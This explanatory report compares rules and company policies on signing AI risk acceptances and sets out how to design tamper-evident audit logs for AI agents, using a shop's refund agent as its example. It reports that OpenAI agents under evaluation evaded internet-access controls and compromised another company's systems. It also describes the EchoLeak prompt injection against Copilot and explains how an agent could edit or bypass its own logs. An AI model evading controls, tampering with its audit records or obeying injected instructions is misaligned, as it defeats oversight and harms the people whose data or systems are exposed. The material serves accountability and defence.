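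For remote biometric systems, Article 12 also requires the log to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. If the authority refuses a request to use the system, the police must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

Nobody can carry out that deletion without knowing which data belong to which authorisation. The rule therefore depends on a link between a person's decision and the records of what the system did, though it does not prescribe an identifier for the two. This link ties an authorisation to a use, which is narrower than tying an acceptance to a residual risk. A judge who permits a search for one suspect has not accepted the system's general rate of false matches. Still, a department that can find and delete the data from one refused search has built most of what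 an agent's owner would need to link risk acceptances to audit records.

### Logging standards are still drafts

Standards bodies are working out what the logging article means in practice. A company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the EU for this purpose is legally presumed to comply with the article, so these standards will probably shape agent logs more than the article does.

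ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is its draft European companion. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for public enquiry, but neither was finished. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists the international standard with 2026 in its number but still lists the German version as a project. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a cover date of May 2026.

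The international and European draft standards for AI system logging both connect logging to risk. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as designed for use with a risk management system. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, the European draft includes risk management activities to identify which events a system should log. The European draft also covers what the deployer should monitor and what the instructions for use must contain.

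A provider following this approach would start from a hazard and ask which events would reveal it. For the hiring agent, the log might need the agent's ranking and the version of the criteria it applied, so that someone can later compare applicants with and without employment gaps. Linking the hazard to a type of event stops engineers from logging only what is convenient. The link alone does not show the reader of a log entry who accepted the hazard, or whether the acceptance was still valid on the day of the entry.

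### US federal agencies must sign

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agent that decides whether to suspend someone's disability payments would qualify.

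Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the plan for reassessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it independently. The assessment includes the results of that review and the signature of the person accepting the risk.

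Of the rules in this section, M-25-21 comes closest to requiring a full acceptance record. The signature is in the same document as the expected effects and the reviewer's findings, so the signatory can't easily claim not to have known about them. The memorandum does not require the head of the agency to sign, so a lower official could be given the task. This can be useful, because the official who runs the benefits programme probably understands an error in payments better than a department secretary does. But M-25-21 has no rule like the military's, which requires progressively more senior people to accept serious and high risks, so an agency could let the manager who wants the agent also accept its risk.

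The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use. The officer must decide in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also keep a central list of waivers and report them to OMB. Waivers are risk acceptances, and a central list makes them easier to find than safeguards omitted without a record.

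Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had adopted these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. OMB can ask for the documentation. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can also examine it under their general powers.

A separate memorandum from 2021, M-21-31, covers event logs. It told agencies to keep logs of activity on their systems for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. The total of 30 months is five times the EU's minimum. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI after deployment, but an agency can comply with both memoranda without putting an identifier from the signed assessment in any log. The assessment would stay with the programme office, separate from the security team's logs.

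### Developers of the most capable models

Different rules apply to the companies that train the largest models. These rules cover the decision to release a model or use it inside the company, which is made before the shop buys anything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs the code sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, decides whether its model meets them, and reports to the AI Office. In the report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It keeps its documentation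 for at least ten years.

It is unusual to ask for the conditions under which the justification fails, but doing so would improve most acceptance records. For example, the head of customer service could have written that the €400 estimate would no longer hold if more than one refund in 50 was wrong. Anyone with access to the refund log could then check whether the acceptance was still valid.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also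 publish a report that includes a summary of the risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role in it.

Some of the information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Larger developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, since agents may do much of their work inside the company before any customer has access. If a company removes trade secrets or security details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

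California's SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal governance and how the company uses assessments to decide whether to deploy, but lets the company choose who makes that decision. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same design after amendments. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and places oversight in an office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

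Only the developers' own policies specify who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) assigns the review to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which examines one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which the framework explicitly says includes accepting any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

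Under this arrangement, the group advises and leadership decides. Leadership can depart from the group's recommendation, and the record can show that disagreement. However, the person who makes the decision also has the most to gain from a release. The board's effectiveness as a check depends on how early it sees the reports and how often it uses its power.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to make the final decision together, based on similar reports about capabilities and safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, also received the decision. Version 3 (February 2026) introduced regular public risk reports giving the company's view of the overall risk from its models, so that outsiders can read the reasoning as well as the result.

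Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, but SB 53 makes it somewhat harder to do so quietly. A large developer must now publicly explain any material change and can face a penalty for not following its published framework.

None of this covers an agent that a developer's customer builds. If the shop builds its refund agent on a model from one of these companies, the developer has accepted the risk of releasing the model, perhaps after months of testing whether it helps with weapons or large cyberattacks. That decision did not cover the shop's risk that a customer lies about a mug to get a refund. The shop can cite the developer's signature in its own risk acceptance, but only as evidence.

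### British finance relies on the manager already responsible

The UK has no general AI act. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks, insurers and advisers treat customers, applies its existing rules to AI. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good practice in AI and areas for improvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 short case studies and covers tools built in-house, bought from a supplier, embedded in other systems or used by staff to support decisions. The examples, which the FCA describes as illustrative, also cover AI agents.

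The publication creates no new requirements for records, retention periods or signatures. According to the National Law Review's summary, *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes monitoring, clear escalation routes, trained people in oversight roles, a stated risk appetite, and meaningful rather than box-ticking human oversight. The regulator also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which led to gaps in documentation and auditability.

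These observations cover some firms, with no count, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they describe acceptance by default in an industry with long experience of keeping records.

A regulated firm has to know who is responsible for the agent. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. It also recommends mapping where the firm uses AI, including through suppliers that rely on AI themselves. That map is in effect a register of agents and would be the natural place to store the identifier of each agent's current risk acceptance.

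Under British financial law, senior managers already have written statements of their responsibilities, and the FCA can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A signed risk acceptance with its evidence attached is good protection for such a manager, who therefore has a personal reason to keep one. But a manager who writes mainly to defend themselves later may produce a long document that explains little.

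More recent FCA guidance deals with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when a third party supplies the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. They also need to prepare for customers' own agents by establishing what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A bank that accepts a payment from a customer's agent would want that permission in its own records, because the outcome of a dispute may depend on it.

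Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses are hard to report without usable logs, because there is no injured customer to draw attention to them. The article also cites a Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October 2026, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part and may overstate use across the sector, but it shows that the rules would apply to technology already in use.

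### Does any rule make the acceptance and the log refer to each other?

A rule could require enough information to trace a signed risk acceptance to every action the agent took under it, or to trace a logged action to the acceptance in force at the time.

For ordinary agents, none of these rules requires a link in either direction between risk acceptances and audit records, though police searches of recorded footage are a partial exception. M-25-21 requires the signature but doesn't tie it to logs. The AI Act requires logs, and its risk management article requires the provider to consider data from real use in its risk assessment. A quarterly summary could meet that requirement even if it couldn't be traced back to individual log entries. The developers' policies name a decision-maker, but they cover a model that thousands of customers will run in their own agents.

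A law could require a link between risk acceptances and audit records and leave the format open, as ISO 14971 does when it requires traceability for each hazard and lets the manufacturer decide how to provide it. The case for leaving the link out of the law rests on the difficulty of fixing a format. The AI Act covers systems as different as exam grading and medical imaging, and a field that suits one may be useless in another. Legislators in 2024 would also have had to choose the format before most companies had run an agent.

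Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". For an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day under changing permissions, a regulator could reasonably argue that the log must also record the configuration and the controls in force. This interpretation might provide part of the link between an action and the person who accepted its risk, but nobody can rely on it until a court, a guideline or a finished standard adopts it. Until then, a company can comply with every rule in the table and still be unable to make that link.

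| Rule | What goes on record | Minimum retention | Who decides or signs | Who may inspect | Link between acceptance and log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, provider | Risk management, technical documentation, logs | 10 years for documents, 6 months for logs | A named person signs the declaration of conformity; nobody need sign for residual risk | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | Not required |
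| EU AI Act, deployer | Logs under its control | 6 months | Assigned overseers, with no signature | As for the provider | Not required |
| EU AI Act, police searches of recorded footage | Each use, in the police file | No separate period for the file; 6 months for logs | Judicial or administrative authority | Market surveillance and data protection authorities | Implied by the duty to delete data after a refusal |
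| M-25-21 | Impact assessment, independent review, waivers | None specific to the assessment; 30 months for event logs under M-21-31 | The person accepting the risk signs; the chief AI officer grants waivers | OMB, inspectors general, Government Accountability Office | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Model report with reasons for accepting the risk | 10 years | The company decides who | AI Office | Not required |
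| SB 53 and the similar RAISE Act | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | 5 years for redacted material under SB 53 | The company decides who | State authorities | Not required |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | None stated | Chief executive or a designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board and its safety committee | Not required |
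| Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | None stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not required |
| FCA publication | No new record; existing rules apply | As in existing rules | The responsible senior manager answers for it | FCA | Not required |

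## What should an AI agent's audit record contain, and how is it protected?

The EU AI Act lets whoever builds the system choose most of a log's fields. One way to choose them is to ask what an investigator would need after an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into faults in how developers built the system, conditions at the time (such as a malicious web page), and errors in how the agent handled the task. They list the information that would help tell these causes apart.

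Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Outsiders can't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that to find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and a change log for Microsoft's defences.

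### The fields and the questions they answer

For the refund on the broken mug, a useful record would look roughly like this.

| Field | Question it answers | The mug refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and who owns it? | The refund agent, owned by customer service |
| Model and prompt version | Was this the configuration somebody approved? | Exact model version, with a fingerprint of the instructions and tools |
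| Person or system it acts for | On whose behalf did it act? | The shop, in a chat started by the customer on order 4417 |
| Permissions in force | What could the agent have done at that moment? | Refunds up to €100, with the block on second refunds active |
| Inputs read | What could have influenced the action? | The customer's message, the photo and the order |
| Tool call | What did the agent request? | The refund tool, order 4417, €80 |
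| Result | What changed? | The payment provider sent €80 and returned a reference number |
| Approval | Did a person authorise this action, and what did they see? | None needed below €100 |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Request at 14:02:07, payment at 14:02:09 |

Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, recommends that a policy layer outside the model make each authorisation decision and record it with the policy version applied, to capture the permissions in force.

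An audit record is also more useful if it separates what the model requested from what ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses different fields for the action the model proposed, the command the software executed, and the effect. Suppose the model proposes a refund of €8 and a bug in the surrounding software turns it into €80. A log with only the final amount would make this look like the model's mistake.

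Inputs are the hardest field to fill, because they include everything the agent read and sometimes the state of the tool it was using. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, where an investigator may need to know what was in the cart before, during and after the agent's visit. Similarly, an investigator looking into the refund agent may need to know whether order 4417 already had a refund when the agent looked it up.

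Researchers disagree about whether to store the model's stated reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it may contain a false assumption or an undesirable plan, but they add that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Where the contract allows it, keeping the reasoning seems the better default, because a company can then decide later how much to trust it, which is impossible if it was never stored.

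Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test on synthetic data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for safety checks and for delegations between agents. Queries on structured fields returned only relevant records. With a plain text search, about 1% of the results for safety checks and 8% of those for delegations were relevant. The researchers designed both the log and the queries, so the gap may be different in other systems.

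### Three approaches to logging

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool an agent uses, but makes the arguments and results optional. It also says software should not capture prompts and outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. With the default settings, the log of the mug refund would show that the refund tool ran without an error, but not the order or the amount.

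These conventions are for monitoring, where developers often keep only a sample of events to save money. A sample is enough to measure how fast an agent responds, but it probably won't include the one refund that a customer disputes. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, also reports that the conventions were still marked as in development on 21 August 2026 and had no official release.

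FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, starts from how much is at stake and describes four tiers:

- **Tier 0** keeps only basic security logs and relies on people to check the agent's work. The organisation writes down why it chose to keep so little.
- **Tier 1** records data flows, tool calls and outcomes, which is enough to reconstruct what happened but not why.
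- **Tier 2** adds an explanation that the agent writes before each tool call.
- **Tier 3** adds full context, real-time monitoring and cryptographic protection against undetected changes.

The document required at Tier 0 is in effect a risk acceptance, because someone agrees in writing to do without the evidence. Tier 2 costs more because the model has to generate extra text. FINOS warns that the Tier 2 explanation may be incomplete if the provider hides the model's internal reasoning.

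Leaving cryptographic protection until Tier 3 makes less sense, because Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of their full system at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. An organization that can't justify paying for written explanations could still make its Tier 1 log tamper-evident.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes the most detailed format of the three. It is an internet-draft by Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI. Internet-drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif's draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, and the IETF's page for the March version lists no publication stream. The latest version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

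Sharif's draft requires every record to identify the agent, its software version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the time. The record must also show whether the logging software wrote it before, during or after the action. A log entry written after a payment was refused doesn't prove that a check stopped the payment. For high-risk systems, the draft requires one record before any action that moves money and another after it. If the system crashes between the payment and the second record, the first still shows that a payment was about to happen.

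The draft's account of the law is less reliable. It says Article 12(2) of the AI Act requires logs to follow recognised standards, but that paragraph lists the purposes of logging, as FINOS sets out. It also calls ISO/IEC 24970 a standard on life cycle processes, although ISO's catalogue lists it as a standard on AI system logging. A company that adopts the format should check the legal requirements separately.

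| | OpenTelemetry | FINOS | Sharif's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In development | Industry guidance | Individual proposal |
| Amount of the refund | Optional | With the outcome, from Tier 1 | Only as a hash |
| Permissions in force | No field, though a list of tools is possible | Policies considered, in guidance for Tiers 2 and 3 | List of tools recommended at the start of a session |
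| Approval by a person | No field | In guidance for Tiers 2 and 3 | Optional field for interventions |
| Detecting later edits | Not covered | Tier 3 | Hash chain required, signatures optional |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect privacy, so a reader needs a second store holding the original text to see the €80. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in AIMS, a draft on agent authorisation from an IETF working group. The seven minimum fields in AIMS include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A shop using any of these formats would have to check that its log contains the order number and the amount.

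The coming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, won't settle this either. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft doesn't impose a fixed format and mostly lists error information to log, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. Those entries wouldn't capture an €80 refund to a dishonest customer, because the refund produces no error.

### Who writes the record

Four systems can record what an agent does. The agent can keep its own log. The software around the model, often called scaffolding, can log each request it passes to a tool. The tool can record what it did, as a payment provider does. A network gateway can log all traffic that leaves the company's systems, whichever program sent it.

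Records are stronger evidence when the agent couldn't have changed or skipped them. If the refund agent writes its own log, the same misreading can cause both a wrong refund and a wrong entry about it. Having the scaffolding write the log avoids this, because it copies what the model produced. But an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the log file or reach the payment system by another route. This can happen even when the company believes it has closed such routes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got around controls on internet access and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

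The agent does not control the payment provider's record, which shows whether money moved but not what the customer wrote or which policy applied. An investigator therefore needs records from several places and an identifier that connects them.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment that its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

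- For one email, all three records match on the recipient and the attachment, so the email complied.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the approval server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email complied.

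Someone reading only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation for the second email and might have concluded it was properly approved. The shop can make a similar comparison by checking that every payment at the provider matches an entry in the agent's log and that every logged refund matches a payment.

The company that runs an agent may control the log even when the agent can't alter it. Sharif argues that an independent recording component has no incentive to omit anything, but the company that operates it might have one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems.

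### A hash chain with three refunds

Hash chains make edits to a log detectable. They are much older than AI agents: *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, traces them to work by Haber and Stornetta on timestamping documents. Each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, || means joining the two together, and H is the hash function. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose output takes 64 characters to write out. A toy function is easier to check by hand: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund in euros, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. Starting from h₀ = 0, refunds of €80, €35 and €60 give:

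- h₁: 31 × 0 + 80 = 80, and the remainder is **80**
- h₂: 31 × 80 + 35 = 2,515, and the remainder is **521**
- h₃: 31 × 521 + 60 = 16,211, and the remainder is **259**

Suppose an employee takes €60 and later changes a recorded refund from €35 to €95 to account for the missing money. Anyone who recomputes that record's hash gets 581, but the log contains 521. If the employee replaces 521 with 581, the next record's hash comes out as 125, but the log contains 259. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every hash from that point on.

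If the employee does this, the log is consistent again and ends in 125. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 259, can tell that the log has changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks and logs an agent's actions on a separate machine, has the same limit. Someone with enough access can rewrite its whole log, and only a hash held elsewhere would reveal the change.

The toy function would be useless in practice, because a refund of €1,032 gives the same hash as one of €35. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

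### What an intact chain can hide

A hash chain detects changes made after a record was written, so it can't detect a record that was false from the start. If the log lists a customer's photo of a broken mug, but the customer never sent a photo, the hash covers the false entry and every check succeeds.

It also can't reveal an unlogged event. If the agent sends a fourth refund by a route that bypasses the logging software, the three hashes remain 80, 521 and 259. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the software only numbers the entries it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. Their tests detected every edited, deleted and reordered entry, as the mathematics predicts, but didn't measure how many events never reached the log.

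Someone can also delete records from the end of the chain. If the employee deletes the €60 refund, the remaining records still form a valid chain ending in 521. A reader can detect the deletion only with a copy of 259 stored elsewhere.

Sharif's format is particularly exposed to this because each session starts a new chain, so deleting an entire session leaves the others intact. Removing the end of a session makes it look as if the agent crashed, since the format treats any session without a closing record as a crash. The draft recommends storing the final hash of each session in a separate system, but doesn't require it.

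### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular secret key approved a record. The employee could recalculate the hashes without a key, but couldn't produce valid signatures for the altered records. This helps only if the employee can't get the key. If it is stored on the agent's machine, an intruder who takes over the machine can sign anything. The signer can also sign a false record, and a signature on each entry doesn't reveal that later entries are missing.

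A partial remedy is to change the key after each entry and destroy the old one, so that an intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in. *NovaFabric* credits the underlying work to Schneier and Kelsey. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that entries written after the break-in still aren't trustworthy.

An outside witness can expose changes to past records by holding a copy of the latest hash. The shop could send the hash every hour to its auditor, to a timestamping service that signs it with the time, or to a public log that nobody can change unnoticed. The witness sees only the hash, so the shop doesn't reveal any customer data. If the shop processes 200 refunds spread evenly over the day and sends the hash hourly, an intruder could rewrite the records of about eight refunds without conflicting with the witness's copy.

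Some designs publish the hashes on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events but consider it justified only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral witness. They consider a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting sufficient for internal audits, so the refund agent probably doesn't need a blockchain.

The witness can't supply the records. If the shop deletes its log, the auditor can prove that the log existed but can't recover its contents. An agreement with a witness should also cover who keeps a copy of the records and who can demand to see it.

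### Why rerunning the model is not enough

Running an agent again from its stored configuration may not reproduce its decision about a refund. Ordinary software often gives the same result when rerun, but a language model may produce a different answer from the same input because it usually chooses each word, or part of a word, partly at random. A developer can set a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of its fields, describes the seed as only making the same result "more likely".

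Rounding differences are one reason the same input can produce different answers. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place, and a busy server may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Occasionally, this changes the choice of a word, which changes everything after it. If each of 1,000 choices had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, the whole answer would match only about 37% of the time.

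Conditions may also have changed by the time of a rerun. The provider may have retired the model, or the same name may now refer to a newer version, so the log should contain the exact version that answered, not just the name the shop requested. In a rerun of the mug case, order 4417 would already have a refund.

The shop therefore has to store what the agent received and produced: the full prompt, the results from each tool, the model's output, and the settings. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators of a serious incident may need access to the same model version and software environment, which only the developer may be able to provide.

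With those records, an investigator can use reruns as experiments. If they suspect that a sentence in the customer's message tricked the agent, they could run the model on the stored inputs 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If the model pays 90 times with the sentence and five times without it, the sentence probably mattered. The reruns are evidence of how the model tends to behave, but the stored output is still the only record of what it did that day.

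### Storage, personal data and secrets

Storage costs little for an agent like this one. If each refund generates ten events, the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured add up to about 1 megabyte a day. The full text takes more space. If each refund involves ten model calls and each call sends 50 kilobytes, the total is 100 megabytes a day, or about 36 gigabytes a year. Each call usually includes the conversation so far, so the shop can save much of this space by storing each message once.

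Personal data is a harder problem, since prompts contain names, addresses and anything else customers write. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the log. The shop can then let engineers read the log without seeing customers' messages.

Even when a hash replaces the text, someone can guess the original if it is short and predictable, despite Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse the hash. For example, 10,000 possible order numbers and 10,000 possible amounts up to €100 give 100 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes. Mixing a random secret value into the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the secret is stored elsewhere.

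EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, with exceptions such as data a company is legally required to keep. In a hash chain, removing a record breaks the link to the next one. Sharif handles this by replacing the record with a marker that contains the original hash, so the checking software accepts the break. However, someone hiding a bad refund could also replace its record with a marker and give a customer's deletion request as the reason.

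The method in *aiAuthZ* is safer. Its chain covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the content itself, so the company can erase a customer's message without invalidating the chain. The log still shows that the agent made the refund, and the erasure gets its own entry in the chain.

Companies must also decide how long to keep the text, subject to any legal minimum. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that make purchases or handle financial decisions. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a shop relies on its model provider's copy, that copy may therefore be deleted before a customer complains.

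Finally, logs can contain passwords and access keys. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent's activity log may include login details that a user gave the agent. Anyone who can read such a log could sign in as that user, and sending a copy to an outside auditor would give the auditor the same access. The logging software should remove secrets before it writes and hashes the record, and store only an identifier for the key the agent used. If a secret gets through anyway, the company should cancel it straight away, because deleting it from the log doesn't remove existing copies.

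## How can a risk acceptance be linked to an agent's audit records?

An agent's log can contain every field an investigator might want, and a hash chain that exposes later edits, without showing who agreed to run the agent at that level of risk. Research on monitoring tends to have a similar gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on validating AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards but no full system that connects requirements, evidence from live use and audit-ready records. To link a risk acceptance to the log, a company needs a machine-readable acceptance record, identifiers that join it to the log, and routine checks that follow those identifiers from the record to the log and back.

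### What goes into the acceptance record

In an invented example, the online shop adds a second agent, which sends customers 500 emails a week about their deliveries. Each email includes the delivery address so the customer can catch a mistake. The hazard is that an email gives one customer's home address to another. As a hazard control, a filter in the email tool compares any address in the message with the address on the order and blocks the message if they differ.

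Before launch, staff have the agent draft 4,000 emails from old orders. Ten of them, or 1 in 400, have the wrong address. Staff also plant 50 wrong addresses, and the filter catches 48, so it misses about 1 in 25. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful email in 10,000. The head of customer service accepts that rate for 90 days.

| Field | Entry for the delivery agent |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | RA-07, version 1 |
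| Hazard | H-12: an email gives one customer's home address to another |
| Hazard controls and evidence | Address filter in the email tool; drafting test T-30 (10 errors in 4,000) and filter test T-31 (48 of 50 caught) |
| Residual risk | One harmful email in 10,000, or 2.6 a year at 500 emails a week |
| Scope | Configuration fingerprint 7c1e; order database (read only) and email tool; delivery emails only; at most 600 a week |
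| Signatory and authority | Head of customer service, under the shop's risk policy, after viewing T-30 and T-31 |
| Reasons | Customers spot wrong addresses before dispatch, which they couldn't do if the email left the address out |
| Dissent | The data protection officer expects the filter to miss neighbours in the same block of flats |
| Conditions | Five, each with a log field that tests it |
| Expiry | 30 August 2026, 90 days after signing |
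| Review triggers | A second harmful email; a new estimate above one in 10,000; a planned change to the model, tools or instructions |

Each record covers one hazard, because each hazard has its own controls and evidence, but somebody still has to judge the agent's total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes overall risk acceptance as underdeveloped for the most capable models and says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The shop can at least keep a short, separately signed parent record that lists every acceptance for the agent.

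The evidence for a risk acceptance should come from the deployment it covers. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger of claims and evidence in which evidence never transfers from one deployment to another. Under this rule, the shop couldn't cite the refund agent's test results for the delivery agent, even if both use the same model. The rule is strict, but it makes sense here because the two agents have different tools and read different text, so the refund results would be weak evidence of how the delivery agent handles addresses.

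When the shop estimates residual risk, it should also record what it doesn't know. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that assurance arguments for agents should track residual unknowns, along with delegated authority, changes in assumptions, and events that invalidate the argument. For the delivery agent, the main unknown is whether the filter catches the agent's own mistakes as often as it catches the ones staff planted.

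The scope of a risk acceptance should contain only things a program can compare with log entries, such as a tool name, a message type and a weekly maximum. If the scope were "customer communications", people would argue about whether a marketing email counts.

The record should include the signatory's name and job title, and cite the rule that gives them authority to accept a risk of this size. In the US military, who has that authority depends on the risk level. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, records the evidence the approver viewed and the exact revision of the plan they authorised. A list of viewed documents would show if the head of customer service never opened the filter test, though it doesn't prove that anyone read the documents carefully.

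*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety cases in safety-critical industries require developers to document everything they did to resolve a residual risk. The risk owner then chooses between accepting the risk and spending more to reduce it. The reasons recorded for an acceptance should therefore cover the options the shop turned down. The dissent is most useful when it makes a prediction that staff can check, rather than only saying "Not comfortable with this". For example, staff can use the data protection officer's point about blocks of flats to decide where to plant the next test errors.

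If a condition of the risk acceptance fails, the acceptance no longer covers the agent's actions. If a review trigger occurs, the signatory must reconsider the acceptance, but the agent may keep running in the meantime. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) states that a company should reassess after changes of policy, model or evidence, and after expiry.

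### Joining the record to the log

The audit record of every consequential action (one that changes something outside the agent) includes the identifier of the risk acceptance in force. For the delivery agent, this covers sending an email but not looking up an order. The acceptance, in turn, lists the log field used to check each of its conditions.

| Condition | Log field that tests it | Who writes the field |
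| --- | --- | --- |
| The address filter is on | State of the controls, in each email's audit record | Email tool |
| The configuration matches the tested one | Configuration fingerprint, in each email's audit record | Software around the model |
| The agent sends at most 600 emails a week | Number of deliveries from the agent's account | Mail gateway |
| Staff check 50 sent emails a week | Reviewer, email identifier and result | Review tool |
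| Staff test the filter each month with ten planted errors | Test identifier and number caught | Test program |

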